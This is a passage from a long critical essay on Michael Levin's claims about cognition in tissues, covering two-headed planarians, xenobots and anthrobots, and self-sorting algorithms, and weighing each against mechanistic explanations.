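Levin's group uses the term "target morphology" for the anatomy at which regrowth and remodelling stop, and Levin treats it as the set-point of a feedback system. A later paper, *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, says that voltage patterns store "rough anatomical setpoints". The two-headed worms fit this description well, because all 100 of them grew two heads again. The cryptic worms are harder to explain this way, because they sometimes grow one head and sometimes two, while a set-point of either number should produce the same result every time.

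Durant and colleagues propose a model of the cryptic worms that fits the numbers better. In a normal worm, they suggest, a signal passes from head to tail and makes the normal outcome almost certain. Octanol interrupts the signal, so the processes that build heads and tails compete at the rear wound, and the outcome is random. If the tail wins, the new tail is depolarised, which prevents the signal from restarting. The worm looks normal, but the next cut starts the competition again. Making the tail's cells more negative restores the signal, which would explain the effect of SCH-28080.

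On this model, the cryptic worm has lost the mechanism that enforced the old body plan and has not acquired a new plan. The two-headed worm is like a house with the thermostat turned from 20 degrees to 25, whereas in the cryptic worm the dial has come loose. The group blurs this difference in its abstract by saying that tissue voltage stores an altered body plan in the normal-looking cryptic worms.

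*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that in another planarian species, some worms that were decapitated and briefly treated with octanol grew heads shaped like those of other species, although their genes were unchanged. Levin adds that the worms eventually remodel these heads into the shape normal for their own species. Unlike the cryptic worms, which had normal anatomy but an unreliable target, these worms kept their target while their anatomy changed. This is good evidence that a worm's present form can differ from the form it will rebuild.

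But a lasting change need not be a change of set-point. A light switch stays where someone leaves it without comparing its position with anything, and Durant and colleagues call the voltage pattern a bistable switch. For Levin, a system that pursues goals must be able to measure its present state, store a set-point, and reduce the difference between them. The voltage pattern could plausibly store the set-point, but the 2017 experiments did not identify what measures the worm's anatomy or compares it with what is stored.

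### Reaching the same form by another route

There is better evidence for error correction in some other animals, such as frogs. As a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions. Levin's group made tadpoles with these organs in the wrong places. Most still became largely normal frogs, because the organs took unusual paths to the right places, with some overshooting and coming back. If each organ had moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frogs' faces would have been as scrambled as the tadpoles'.

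Levin borrows a test of minimal mentality from the psychologist William James: "fixed ends with varying means". He says tissue solves a problem when it reaches its usual form by an unusual route. An unusual starting point is not enough, since a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the side. Newt kidney tubules can form by an unusual route. A cross-section normally contains eight to ten cells around a central channel. When experimenters enlarge the cells, fewer of them form the same kind of channel. If the cells are big enough, a single one bends around itself to make the channel, which depends on the cell's internal skeleton rather than on the usual interactions between cells.

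In Levin's most striking example, barium, which blocks potassium channels, destroys a planarian's head. The worm then changes the activity of relatively few genes and grows a new head that tolerates barium. Planarians do not meet barium in the wild, so evolution is unlikely to have prepared a specific response, and Levin argues that their cells turn over too slowly for selection among them to explain the result. Random search was enough for Ashby's homeostat but would take far too long in a whole genome. Levin suggests that the cells may treat barium like other, familiar causes of depolarisation and use a similar remedy. If so, the feat is less mysterious but also less clearly intelligent. A smoke alarm likewise responds to smoke from a material invented after the alarm was built, because it detects something that many kinds of smoke have in common.

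### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. On a diagram with axes for space and time, he marks how far an agent's goals extend in each. He calls the resulting shape a cognitive light cone, after the light cone in relativity theory, which is the region of space and time that a signal can reach. A bacterium follows local chemical gradients, with little memory and a very short horizon. A dog remembers and plans more, but cannot care about what will happen in the next town two weeks from now. A person can work for a cause that will outlast her. Seeing distant stars does not give an animal a large cone, because the diagram measures the reach of its goals and not of its senses.

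According to Levin, single cells in a flatworm regulate small local quantities, but together they regulate the shape of the whole body. He proposes that gap junctions make this possible. Receptors on a cell's surface detect chemical messages from outside, but a surge of calcium that comes through a gap junction is already inside the cell, and nothing marks it as coming from a neighbour. Each cell therefore responds to its neighbour's injury as if it were its own. Levin says that this blurs the boundaries between the cells' memories and lets the cells act toward a common goal.

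He describes cancer as the reverse process, in which gap junctions close and a cell's goals shrink back to its own survival and multiplication. He cites experiments in which changes to the electrical connections between cells caused melanoma without genetic damage, or suppressed tumours that cancer genes would otherwise have caused. These results matter for medicine whether or not cells have goals. They show that electrical communication helps restrain growth, and a biologist could say this without mentioning a shrinking self.

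The light cone also does not show whose goal it measures. Nave gives the example of the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which has a goal that extends much farther in space than a dog's. One can reply that the goal belongs to the engineers, but the diagram cannot represent that.

Gap junctions give Levin a partial answer to the question of who draws the boundary. Cells open and close these junctions, so the extent of a connected tissue is a physical fact that an experimenter can measure, whereas Friston selected the eight units in his soup. But in the 2017 experiments, the unit that grew one head or two was a fragment whose edges the experimenters had cut with a scalpel.

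### Ranking systems by what changes them

Levin also ranks systems on an axis of "persuadability", according to the most effective way to change what they do. To change a mechanical clock, one has to alter its mechanism. A thermostat's owner can reset its target without understanding its wiring. An animal can learn from rewards and punishments, and a person may change course after hearing a good argument. The higher a system is on the axis, the less one needs to know about its inner workings to change its behaviour, because the system makes more of the necessary changes itself. For instance, one could in principle make a pigeon distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts by controlling its neurons individually, but it is far easier to train the pigeon.

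The flatworm experiments bear on the step from clock to thermostat in this ranking. Levin asks whether the process that builds a body might belong with the thermostat, so that one could rewrite its set-point without rewiring the machine. Octanol does interfere with the wiring by blocking the connections between cells, but only for a few days, while the change in anatomy lasts. The two-headed worms therefore fit the second level, the thermostat's, fairly well, and nothing in the 2017 results places their regeneration higher on Levin's scale.

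The 1943 ranking is an explicit source for this framework. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* cites Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow to support its broad definition of cognition and names them among those whose view of goals it builds on. It cites them again when it calls simple homeostatic circuits the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, in reply to people who object that thermostats have no goals. Levin also reproduces a version of their ranking in a figure and hopes to connect it with future measurements of how well different systems look ahead and avoid getting stuck. He presents his work as a continuation of cybernetics, whereas with some other modern theories one might have to infer the connection from a resemblance.

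Levin's scale distinguishes more finely between organisms and machines than the 1943 cybernetic ranking, which put a target-seeking torpedo in the same class as an amoeba. If someone managed to train the amoeba and not the torpedo, Levin would rank the amoeba higher. But he also takes the equivalence further than Rosenblueth and colleagues, who equated only the behaviour of organisms and machines. Levin denies that any material is special, and applies words such as "memory", "preference" and "stress" to cells and tissues.

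He also rejects the scare quotes that would mark these words as metaphors. He writes that there is no absolute difference between a system that knows something and one that "knows" it, only a difference in how useful it is to model the system that way. In effect, he accepts the move from "as if" to "is" that Gerard noticed among the cyberneticians, because he sees no further fact about whether the system really knows. But he also says that estimates of a system's intelligence depend on the observer, which makes it unclear what he thinks experimenters discover. When his group learned to rewrite the number of heads a worm grows, the worm moved up the scale because the biologists' knowledge had changed.

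Levin's test of usefulness does at least exclude some things. He refuses to say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition predicts more than thermodynamics does. This answers Taylor's complaint better than the 1943 definitions did. But Levin applies the test inconsistently. Elsewhere he says that a kind of goal-directedness is present throughout physics, and he attributes a degree of it even to single particles, although a physicist gains no more from a theory of a particle's goals than from a theory of a thermos's.

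Levin's other argument for a continuum is that no parent without cognition ever had a child that suddenly had it. He compares cognition with adulthood, which legally begins at 18 although people mature gradually. This supports a gradual transition but does not show that everything has some cognition, because a stone is not even slightly adult. Levin leaves open whether his continuum contains a true zero.

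### Regeneration as active inference

Before he published this framework, Levin worked with Friston on a model of how bodies take shape. *Knowing one's place* (Friston, Levin and colleagues, 2015) offered a proof of principle that cells will assemble themselves into an organism if they all share a model of its form. Each cell has to infer where it belongs from the signals around it, then move and send out signals accordingly.

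A simplified two-cell example shows how identical cells can end up in different roles. Suppose both cells have a model in which the head cell gives off a chemical that the tail cell detects 80% of the time and the head cell detects only 20% of the time. Each cell starts with even odds of being head or tail. If one happens to detect the chemical, Bayes' rule raises its estimated probability of being the tail to 80%. It then gives off less of the chemical, so the other cell is less likely to detect any, and that cell's estimate shifts toward being the head. As each cell acts on its estimate, it makes the other's estimate more accurate. In active inference terms, both reduce their free energy until the signals they receive match their model's predictions.

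*Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* describes a later simulation that uses the same approach with eight cells. The cells start out identical, and each can become any type. The programmers specify a target with a head, a body and a tail, and the cells move and specialise until they form it. The simulation omits cell division for simplicity, although a real flatworm relies on dividing stem cells to regenerate.

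Here the cells' interactions produce the route, but the programmers wrote the target into the model that every cell shares, just as Baltieri and colleagues wrote the resting angle into their model of the governor. They could simulate a two-headed worm by writing in a second head. But to explain the real worms, they would need to derive from the model why blocking gap junctions for three days produces a second head, and why it does so in about a quarter of cases. Durant and colleagues explained those numbers with their model of competing signals, without using active inference.

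According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, the mathematics "allows one to interpret" a system as inferring the causes of its inputs. This describes the cells as if they were making inferences, without claiming that they are. Levin's framework does not depend on Friston's principle. In 2022 he listed the connection between the two as work still to be done, and asked whether minimising surprise was the origin of larger-scale homeostasis or a consequence of it.

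### Did the language of goals lead to the discovery?

People who sympathise with Levin sometimes describe his results in purely cybernetic terms. *Counting with Cilia*, an essay on basal cognition (the study of cognition in organisms with few or no neurons), says that DNA encodes an "error minimization process" or a homeostatic loop, rather than a list of steps. Deflationary readers add only that a thermostat has a homeostatic loop too, so calling the loop cognition tells us nothing more about the worm. Levin, who rejects any sharp contrast between organisms and machines, can accept the comparison. He replies that the cognitive view made strong predictions and "led to the discovery of reprogrammable head number in planaria". He argues that biologists who saw regeneration as clockwork had no reason to look for a target they could rewrite.

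The history supports him only in part. The zoologist Thomas Hunt Morgan knew about two-headed planarians in the early twentieth century, and Durant and colleagues quote him suggesting that differences in electrical potential might decide which end grows a head. Around 1950, other biologists used external electric fields to reverse the polarity of worm fragments. The electrical hypothesis therefore came from molecular and physiological thinking, well before anyone described tissue as a collective intelligence.

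Levin has a better case with the cryptic worms. Other laboratories, and his own in an earlier study, had counted the normal-looking survivors of such treatments as unaffected. To think of cutting them again, a researcher has to suspect that a worm can look normal and still have an altered target. The idea of a stored target naturally suggests this experiment, whereas someone thinking only about which genes were active would seem to have had little reason to try it. But even a thermostat has a stored target that can differ from the current temperature, so the experiment needed only that cybernetic idea, not the claim that tissue has preferences or a self.

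Evolution presumably gave the worm its original target, and the experimenters replaced it, though they couldn't choose which fragments would change. The tissue then restored two heads as reliably as it had once restored one. So far as anyone has shown, the worms did not revise their own aims, which is what Simondon's conversion involves.

### The case against minds in cells

In *Looking for keys in model organisms*, the philosopher Wiktor Rorot (2026) examines how biologists came to use flatworms as a model of cognition and points out a risk of circularity. Neuroscientists know that electrical networks in brains store memories. Someone who finds electrical networks in a regenerating worm may infer that they store memories too, and then present the worm as a simple system for studying how memory works in general. But a memory assumed by analogy with the brain can't support any conclusion about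 the brain. Durant and colleagues reason partly in this way when they suggest that body tissue uses a scheme similar to the one neurons use.

Rorot thinks the circle can be avoided. The flatworm researchers intervened on the electrical signals, and such experiments can provide evidence independent of the comparison with brains. He contrasts this work with "plant neurobiology", whose supporters compared the transport of a plant hormone with the release of neurotransmitters. In a reply that Rorot quotes, Alpi and colleagues said that plant cells share features with all cells, including neurons, but that common molecular principles do not imply similar signalling structures in whole tissues. The same objection applies to some of Levin's arguments. Ion channels and gap junctions occur throughout the body, so their presence in a flatworm's tail is weak evidence that the tail does anything like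 thinking.

Other critics have attacked the more ambitious claim that cells are conscious. In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) define consciousness as the ability to have feelings that give rise to a subjective point of view, and say that the theory that every cell has it lacks evidence or conflicts with established facts. They are not criticising Levin's account of regeneration, which concerns what cells do rather than what they feel. But Levin ends his paper by arguing that some degree of consciousness must be very widespread among living systems, because the mechanisms that may produce it in brains also exist elsewhere. The objection about shared mechanisms applies directly to this argument, since a mechanism may be necessary for consciousness without being enough to produce it.

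The critics' best argument is in *Debunking a myth*, a paper on plant consciousness. It says that supporters of cell consciousness assume a cell's behaviour must be either hard-wired or conscious. But cells have a great deal of adaptive plasticity, which can produce complex and flexible actions without consciousness. One can argue similarly about cognition. The tadpole's wandering eyes show that development is not a fixed sequence of movements, but flexible regulation may be enough to explain them. Levin can answer that he uses "cognition" to include flexible regulation. The disagreement is then partly about what the word means, and his broad definition cannot by itself justify the richer claims about preferences and selves.

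Part of the dispute is factual. *Debunking a myth* says that single cells are capable only of nonassociative learning, such as ceasing to respond to a repeated harmless stimulus. In associative learning, an animal connects two events, as when a dog learns that a bell signals food. Levin cites computer models of gene networks that learn associations, and predicts that experimenters will be able to use rewards to train tissue to grow into a particular shape. In 2022 his laboratory was still testing this.

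A positive result would move tissue above the thermostat on Levin's scale, provided that the experiment had the right control. One group of fragments could receive extra nutrients whenever they grew toward the chosen shape, while a second group received the same nutrients at the same times regardless of how they grew. If both groups ended up with that shape, the nutrients would explain it. If only the first group did, the tissue would have learned from the consequences of its own growth, which a thermostat cannot do.

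## Robots built from living cells

Since 2020, Levin's group has helped to make small moving bodies unlike any known animal. Xenobots are made of cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and anthrobots are made of cells from human airways. Some move by muscle and others by cilia, microscopic hairs that beat in the surrounding fluid. Levin takes these biobots as evidence that no sharp line separates machines from organisms. But even if biobots are hard to classify, a steam engine and a frog may still differ in kind.

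The three main experiments left progressively more of the body to the cells:

| | Xenobots (2020) | Xenobots (2021) | Anthrobots (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Frog skin and heart tissue | Frog skin tissue | One adult human airway cell each |
| Size | About 0.8 mm long | About 3,000 cells | 0.03 to 0.5 mm across |
| Lifespan | Days or weeks | 10 to 14 days | 45 to 60 days |
| Propulsion | Heart muscle | Cilia | Cilia |
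| What people decided | Body shape and position of muscle | Supply of loose cells and, in some trials, the parents' shape | The surrounding medium |
| What the cells did unprompted | Beat in step, closed wounds | Formed balls and grew cilia | Formed the body and the pattern of cilia |

### Designed in a simulator, carved from a frog

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) began with a program that assembled virtual bodies from soft cubes. Some cubes were passive, like skin, and others contracted, like heart muscle. The program started with random bodies, simulated each one, and scored it by how far it travelled in ten seconds. It then replaced the poor performers with randomly altered copies of the better ones and repeated the process. The group ran this search 100 times from different starting populations.

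The first designs were useless in practice. They bounded across simulated dry land with precisely timed muscles and spent 47% of each stride in the air, whereas the real tissue never left the bottom of the dish. So the group moved the simulation under water and gave each muscle cube a random timing, which meant the search had to find shapes that would move forward whatever the timing. Further filters rejected designs that were more than half muscle or had notches so narrow that living tissue would close them.

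To build the best design, biologists sandwiched heart-forming tissue between two pieces of skin-forming tissue, let the layers heal together, and carved the result with forceps and a hot wire. They had injected the embryos with RNA that suppressed cilia, so only muscle could move the finished bodies. Six xenobots, filmed over 27 ten-minute runs, moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. They travelled a much shorter distance when turned upside down, and so did the simulated version.

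The inverted runs are good evidence that the designed shape caused the movement. But Levin's test requires a system to reach the same goal by different means, and an inverted xenobot did not make up the lost distance in some other way. There is also no sign that distance was the xenobot's own goal, since the programmers chose it as the score.

The cells did some things that nobody had designed. The simulation treated the timing of the muscle as noise, but real heart cells synchronised their beating, which helped the xenobots move. The xenobots also closed their own cuts and pushed loose debris into piles. Kriegman and colleagues remark that one cannot expect such spontaneous behaviour from artificial materials unless a designer has selected for it. That seems right about the healing, but simulated xenobots also piled up debris without being selected for it, so the piles need no explanation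 beyond a body of a certain shape moving through debris.

### Copies made by pushing

Frog skin cells can become mobile without being carved into shape. When a biologist removes a piece of skin-forming tissue from a day-old frog embryo, the tissue rounds into a ball, grows cilia, and within five days swims, usually in a spiral. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells of the same kind. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and, over five days, developed into new swimming balls. No new balls formed in dishes that held only loose cells.

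The process soon stopped. In four of five trials, the parents produced a single generation, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim. The group then used simulated evolution to look for a better parent, and it produced a C-shape with one narrow mouth. Kriegman said in the Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication* that no human engineer would have come up with this shape. Three trials with C-shaped parents gave two, three and four generations, and a fungal infection cut short the trial that gave two. The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3, but there were only eight trials in all.

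The C-shaped parents had round offspring, so the experimenters had to carve the successful shape again for every new line. They also supplied all the loose cells, moved the offspring to clean dishes, and picked the 12 largest to be the next parents. Kriegman and colleagues note that the mathematician John von Neumann's theoretical self-replicating machine needed a blueprint and a mechanism for copying it, and that nothing in a xenobot clearly corresponds to either. They take this as a hint that replication can start more simply than people have assumed. Without a clear equivalent of a blueprint, xenobots also have little to pass on that selection could improve.

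The simulator that found the C-shape contained elastic cubes, random forces where the cilia would be, and loose sticky cubes. None of these parts had a goal or a memory, yet the simulator correctly predicted that the C-shape would gather bigger piles. By Levin's test of usefulness, the mechanical account is better here. But the simulation relied on the assumption that a large enough pile would mature into a swimmer. If describing the experiment in terms of goals is useful anywhere, it is useful for that step, which the cells carried out by themselves.

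*There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) argues more broadly that evolution produced cells that can build more than a frog, since they form flat skin when other cells surround them and a swimming ball when left alone. The experiments support this. The paper's description of the ball as a creature that "autonomously explores its environment" is less well supported. The cilia on a tadpole's skin push water past the animal. On a free-floating ball, the same beating pushes the ball through the water, and one would expect slightly uneven cilia to send it along a spiral path.

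### Human cells, and two names for one object

Embryonic frog cells are unusually adaptable, so it was unclear whether other cells would behave similarly. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023), Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues used cells from the lining of adult human lungs. In a thick gel, one such cell multiplies over two weeks into a hollow ball with cilia on the inside. The group dissolved the gel and moved the balls to a thin liquid in non-stick dishes, guessing that this would make the inner and outer layers change places. Within a week, cilia covered the outside, and many of the balls were swimming.

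About half of the 2,281 anthrobots never moved during the three weeks of observation, although most of these had cilia. Those that swam tended to keep moving in the same way. One that was circling, for example, had a 92% chance of still circling in the next half-minute. Anatomy largely accounted for the differences. Small, round anthrobots with cilia all over tended to stay where they were, probably because their cilia pushed equally in every direction. Most of those that swam straight were larger and evenly covered, while most of those that circled had their cilia bunched to one side. One can therefore make a fair guess at an anthrobot's path from the position of its cilia, without considering any goal it might have.

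Anthrobots could also cross a scratch in a sheet of human nerve cells, and they caused the gap to close. Nobody had designed them to do this, but a tissue can promote healing in its neighbour without aiming to. The effect could matter for medicine.

Three other laboratories had recently made balls of human airway cells with the cilia on the outside, by different methods. Those laboratories treated the balls as organoids, simplified organs for studying the lung and its diseases, while Gumuskaya and colleagues measured how theirs moved and called them robots. The xenobots' formal name, "reconfigurable organisms", reflects the same uncertainty about whether to class such things as living tissue or robots. *Biological Robots* (2023) explains the name as a reference to robots made of rearrangeable modules.

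In 2025, *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* followed the body, behaviour and gene activity of anthrobots over their lives, as a zoologist might study a new species. *AggreBots*, from the same year, is closer to engineering. It describes how to configure cilia-driven biobots by guiding how tissue modules join, which gives the designer some of the control that the anthrobot method left to the cells.

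### The argument from intermediate cases

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, a March 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, Levin asks whether a cyborg that is half human cells and half engineered circuitry is a machine or a living thing. He also asks when, in the slow development of an embryo, biochemistry turns into a purposeful mind. He argues that anyone who insists on sharp boundaries will be unable to answer, and that bioengineers will keep producing new cases of this kind.

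Such cases refute the view that everything is either a machine or an organism and never both, but they do not show that machines and organisms are alike. Things can differ greatly without a sharp boundary between them, just as bathwater is pleasant at 38 degrees and burns the skin at 70, although no exact temperature marks the point at which it becomes too hot. The philosopher Robert Hanna (2024) makes a similar complaint about an earlier paper in which Levin and the computer scientist Josh Bongard looked forward to a future without sharp boundaries between evolved and designed systems. He agrees with most of their argument but calls their conclusion a non sequitur.

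Levin's cyborg example is weaker than his embryo example, because an embryo is a single thing that changes by degrees, while a cyborg is a mixture. Salt and sugar can be mixed in any proportion, but every grain is still one or the other. In a body made half of cells and half of circuits, the two might likewise remain distinct wherever they meet.

Xenobots fit neither pattern. They are made entirely of living tissue, but its arrangement is artificial. They resemble animals in their material and in how they heal. However, a program chose the shape of some of them, and they cannot multiply without a supply of cells from outside, which makes them resemble artefacts too. These features vary independently, so placing xenobots halfway along a single line from machine to organism leaves out most of what is interesting about them.

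Some differences between the two ends may also be differences of kind. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* argues that organisms are historical, meaning that each comes from the reproduction of an earlier one, whereas a flame can appear spontaneously. It also argues that a computer's software is independent of its hardware, while an organism's function is inseparable from its material. By the first standard, every cell in a xenobot is historical because it descends from a frog's egg, but the xenobot as a whole usually isn't. Even the xenobots that made new xenobots in 2021 did so only by pushing together cells that were not their own.

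In the *Noema* essay, Levin challenges his opponents to explain why evolution's trial and error, by mutation and selection, should be the only way to make minds when engineers can use the same methods. Xenobots are a fair example for him, because their shapes came from mutation and selection inside a computer. He is right that a thing's origin does not settle what it can do. But xenobots' ability to heal came from the frog cells rather than from the computer's design process.

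*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same biobots. It cites the xenobots of 2020 as frog skin that learned to navigate, and infers that an organism is a subject exploring possibilities, "not a machine running a fixed script". It argues that a system that merely followed physical gradients would fail when it met a new barrier. The 2020 experiment did not test the xenobots against a new barrier, and they moved using heart muscle, which contracts rhythmically in any frog.

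*Cognition spaces* (2026) places natural, artificial and hybrid systems on one map and discusses what kinds of mind engineers might build that have never evolved. It defines cognition broadly, as the capacity to sense, process and respond to information. Biobots may well belong on this map, but so does a thermostat, so being on the map is no reason to call something an agent.

### "Machine" as a way of treating something

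Levin treats "machine" and "agent" as proposals for how to deal with a system. He thinks it is as wrong to claim that living things are machines as to deny it, because both positions assume that there is one correct account of what a system is. An orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat the body as a mechanism, but a psychotherapist would do badly with the same approach. A heating engineer should treat thermostats as having "nano-goals". Experiments determine which approach works in a given case.

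Levin and Watson also take a pragmatist line in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025). They propose "cognition all the way down", the view that the layers of organisation between an organism's genes and its body solve problems as well as being complex. They reject accounts of life as mindless mechanism or computation, and also a dualism of machine and mind.

The pragmatist view fits the airway cells, which were organoids to people who wanted to study lungs and robots to people who wanted something that moved. It also supports only a modest assessment of biobots so far. Their makers carved them, supplied them with loose cells, or changed the liquid around them. None of the three main experiments trained a biobot with rewards or taught it anything. On Levin's scale of persuadability, carving belongs at the level of the clock. Changing the liquid still falls far short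 of training a dog, but it is harder to place because the researchers supplied only a cue and the cells did the rebuilding.

Pragmatism is harder to combine with "cognition all the way down". If "cognition" stands for a set of research tools, the slogan means that those tools will be useful at every level, which could turn out to be false. Levin accepts this when he writes that cognitive descriptions will "live or die by their consequences at the lab bench". Yet in the same essay he writes that memory and learning exist in small networks of chemicals, and that all systems, living or not, have competencies that our models fail to capture, which are claims about the systems themselves. The second claim is also hard to assess, because when a system surprises us, our model may have left out only friction, not a competency.

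The essay resembles the cybernetic equivalence in two ways. It again adapts the 1943 ranking, and like Rosenblueth and colleagues it makes purpose depend partly on the observer. In 2022 Levin had in effect accepted the move from "as if" to "is", but by 2025 he was calling every scientific description a metaphor, which rules out that move.

But the cyberneticians grouped torpedoes with animals because both use their errors to correct their course. Levin no longer relies on that reason. For him, a machine and an animal are purposive in the same sense if the same methods work on both, whatever goes on inside them. He has therefore given up the equivalence as a theory of what purpose is, but he keeps its conclusion that living things need no separate science. He also wants to apply concepts from the behavioural sciences to machines, which reverses the approach of Wiener's generation, who applied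 engineering concepts to organisms.

He writes that some opponents, when pressed, retreat to the narrower claim that machines built so far are nothing like life. He largely agrees, though he expects such claims to have "a very short shelf-life". He therefore accepts that there is a real difference between the ends of his spectrum at present, but denies that it must last.

### A Simondonian reading

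Rijssenbeek and Blok (2025), in *New Encounters Between Life and Technology*, apply Simondon's theory of individuation to synthetic biology. They think the field too easily describes living things as machines, and that traditional philosophy also risks reducing organisms to machines or machines to organisms. Simondon asks how each thing comes into being, so he can find likenesses between the growth of an organism and the development of a technical object without treating them as the same kind of thing. Rijssenbeek and Blok expect this approach to help with borderline cases, and their position does not require a sharp line between organisms and machines. In the abstract of a talk, Rijssenbeek says that working with living material invites engineers to see life and non-life on a more gradual scale.

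Simondon's questions have different answers for biobots that look much alike. A carved xenobot got its shape from outside and, after an hour of healing, kept it for the rest of its life. An anthrobot grew its own shape and then reorganised when its surroundings changed. This is closer to Simondon's living individual, which continues to form throughout its life. The xenobot also shows what Simondon called concretization, in which parts come to serve several functions at once. The designers' program used only two kinds of cube, one that contracted and one that didn't. The tissue that replaced the cubes also healed and kept a rhythm, so the xenobot was more concrete than its design.

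He judges how artificial a thing is by how much human upkeep it needs. Xenobots live off energy stored in the frog's egg, and *Biological Robots* notes that they survive in fresh water without food. Robots made of mammalian cells need growth factors, nutrients and a controlled level of carbon dioxide. By this standard an anthrobot is more artificial than a xenobot, even though nobody carved the anthrobot into shape.

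The reading also suggests an experiment in which swimming anthrobots are put back into the thick gel to see whether their cilia turn inward again. If they did, the form with outward-facing cilia would be one of several that the tissue can move between as conditions change. If they did not, the anthrobot would be more like Simondon's crystal, which takes a new form once and then keeps it.

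## Sorting algorithms credited with competencies

When a biobot does something unexpected, a sceptic can always suspect a mechanism in its cells that biologists have not found yet. Levin's group therefore turned to a system whose rules are all known. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied the short procedures that programming students learn for putting a list of numbers in order. They reported that these procedures cope with defects, temporarily make the list less ordered before ordering it further, and form clusters that no line of the code refers to. They interpreted this as a basal form of intelligence, but most of what they measured follows from the rules by fairly simple arithmetic.

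### Numbers that move themselves

Normally, one program sees the whole list and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own copy of a rule and let all the numbers act in parallel. They used three rules:

- **Bubble:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- **Insertion:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once everything to its left is in order.
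- **Selection:** a number has a target place, at first the leftmost. If the number there is larger, the two swap. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

The list stands for an embryo, whose organs must also end up in the right order from head to tail. The main measure is "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before them (the first number always counts). Here is the bubble rule at work on five numbers:

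| List | Next swap | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 5 1 3 4 | 5 and 1 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 1 5 3 4 | 2 and 1 | 60% | 3 |
| 1 2 5 3 4 | 5 and 3 | 80% | 2 |
| 1 2 3 5 4 | 5 and 4 | 80% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 5 | none | 100% | 0 |

The first swap lowers sortedness because it replaces one badly ordered pair of neighbours with two. The last column, which is not one of the study's measures, counts every pair, neighbours or not, in which the larger number comes first. This count falls at every step, and would for any list, because under all three rules a number swaps only with a larger one to its left or a smaller one to its right. Such a swap corrects that pair and cannot increase the number of wrong pairs among the rest.

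Bubble sort and insertion sort swap only neighbours, so each swap puts exactly one pair in the right order. A random list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and on average half of them, 2,475, are in the wrong order. Both algorithms should therefore need about 2,475 swaps. Zhang and colleagues counted averages of 2,449 and 2,483.

### Defects and detours

To imitate damaged tissue, Zhang and colleagues "froze" up to three of the 100 numbers. Some frozen numbers could not start a swap but could still be moved by others, and some could not move at all. When the list stopped changing, the group counted as errors any numbers smaller than the one before. The self-moving versions made fewer errors than the centrally controlled ones. With one, two and three immovable numbers, selection lists ended with fewer errors on average (1.0, 1.96 and 2.91) than bubble lists (1.91, 3.72 and 5.37). With frozen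 numbers that others could move, bubble lists had fewer errors (0, 0.8 and 2.64) than selection lists (2.24, 4.36 and 13.24).

The bubble rule swaps only neighbours, so a frozen number divides the list into two parts that cannot exchange numbers, and the rule finds no way around it. Each part sorts itself and stops, usually leaving one error on each side of the frozen number. If the frozen numbers are in random places, the expected number of errors is 1.90 for one frozen number, 3.67 for two and 5.35 for three, very close to the reported averages.

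Counting only errors between neighbours also makes the outcome look better than it is. If the 3 is immovable in the list 4 5 3 1 2, nothing can move. The list has only two such errors, but eight of its ten pairs are in the wrong order. The selection rule gets past an immovable number because its swaps can jump over it. The other numbers can then be sorted, which leaves about one error for each immovable number, as Zhang and colleagues found. The two rules differ here in how far apart the swapped numbers can be, and neither contains a step for dealing with defects.

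Zhang and colleagues call a temporary loss of sortedness followed by a gain "delayed gratification". They take the idea from William James, who contrasted a magnet held back by a barrier with a lover who goes around a wall. Their score is the rise minus the preceding drop, divided by the drop. In the five-number example, sortedness drops by 20 points and then rises by 40, for a score of 1. With three frozen numbers instead of none, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for bubble sort and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. The group concluded that bubble and insertion sort do not backtrack at random, because they backtrack more when there are defects.

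This conclusion has several problems. Most of bubble sort's score is present even when there is no obstacle. The score is also a ratio, so it can rise because the recoveries are larger or the drops smaller, without any more backtracking. The centrally controlled versions of bubble sort and insertion sort show the same upward trend, so the trend does not depend on giving each number its own rule.

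A more serious problem is that whether the list backtracks depends on the measure. Sortedness sometimes falls, but the number of wrongly ordered pairs never rises. By that measure, the list behaves like James's magnet and can get stuck in the same way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin says that the first step in looking for a goal is to imagine what space a system is working in. The choice of space therefore matters, and under an equally natural choice here, the list never backtracks.

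### Why numbers with the same rule cluster

The most surprising result came from lists in which half the numbers, chosen at random, followed one rule and half followed another. These lists still sorted themselves completely. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often neighbouring numbers followed the same rule. This share starts at 0.5, because the rules are assigned at random, and must return to about 0.5 once the numbers are in order, but it rose during sorting. As a control, they used numbers that all followed one rule but each carried one of two labels. The last column is for lists in which each value from 1 to 10 appeared ten times.

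| Rules in the list | Peak in control | Peak with two rules | Peak with repeated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
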